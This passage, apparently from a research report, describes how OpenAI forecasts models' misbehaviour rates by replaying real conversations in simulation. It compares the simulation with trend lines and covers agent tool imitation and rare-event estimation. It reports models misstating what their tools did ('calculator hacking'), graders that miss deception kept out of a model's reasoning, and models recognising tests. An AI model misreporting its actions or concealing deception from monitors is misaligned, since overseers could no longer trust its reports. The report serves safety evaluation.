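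In the registered comparison, the simulation likewise did not beat the assumption that nothing would change on average (p = 0.66), though it was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, but could pick out the behaviours for which the simulation forecast a change that large. There were eight of these, and the simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for four of them.

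Williams and colleagues also published the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content for all four releases, so a trend line can be tested directly. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies. The second column extends a straight line through the logarithms of the rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, treating these releases as equally spaced.

| Behaviour | Line through three releases | No change from GPT-5.2 | Simulation | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
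|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 4.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 16.4 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Hate | 30.8 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 87.8 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 18.3 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 14.8 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 9.1 | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Other sexual content | 88.0 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
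| Self-harm | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The trend line did best, with a median error of a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.5 for the simulation, and it was closer for six of the nine behaviours. This is weak support for extrapolating from three releases, because it comes from one forecast date and a single change in training could have moved several of these behaviours together. A line through only the last two releases would have been too low by a factor of 14 for extremism and nearly 5 for hate. The three-release line's 95% prediction interval for hate runs from practically 0% to practically 100%, so there was no reason to trust the line beforehand.

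The simulation can predict changes that earlier releases don't foreshadow. GPT-5.2 misstated what its tools had done in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. It also predicted the direction of changes better than OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse difficult prompts that have led to misbehaviour before. In 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the usual tests 7 times.

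### Where the simulation went wrong

The largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations after release. Any difference from its real replies then had to come from the simulated environment, not from a change in what users asked. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause was a difference between the software it used for the simulation and the software it used for ChatGPT, which it has since fixed.

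The audit for new behaviours has succeeded once so far. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective run of the audit found it in simulated conversations. The behaviour was fairly common, so this is little evidence of how well the audit would find something rarer or better hidden. Some of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, and would miss deception that a model had learned to leave out of that reasoning.

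Using real conversations largely avoids the problem of evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that change, and because it would be unsafe to let an untested model act on live systems. OpenAI used another AI model to imitate the tools, working from about 120,000 records of its own staff using coding agents. When that model had copies of the original files, past tool responses and read-only network access, an AI judge picked the imitation as the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when it had none of these.

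Outsiders can run a less accurate version using public chat data. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents. WildChat's short exchanges contain little of the tool use and long-running work in which those failures occur.

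### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, but it would happen about 100 times over a billion real conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events in stages. They test a batch of random prompts, keep those with the most extreme results, try variations on them, and repeat. If 10% of prompts pass each of two stages and 20% of the final batch trigger the behaviour, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. With as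 few as 200 tests, they estimated how often models give extremely long answers. Their prompts are artificial strings of words, so the results are useful for comparing models but not for estimating rates in real use.

A developer could also apply the extreme-value method to replayed conversations, which would make the prompts more realistic. It would still miss failures that depend on something absent from the old conversations. For example, if a new model can access users' bank accounts and its predecessor could not, replaying the predecessor's conversations would give the new model no opportunity to misuse that access.
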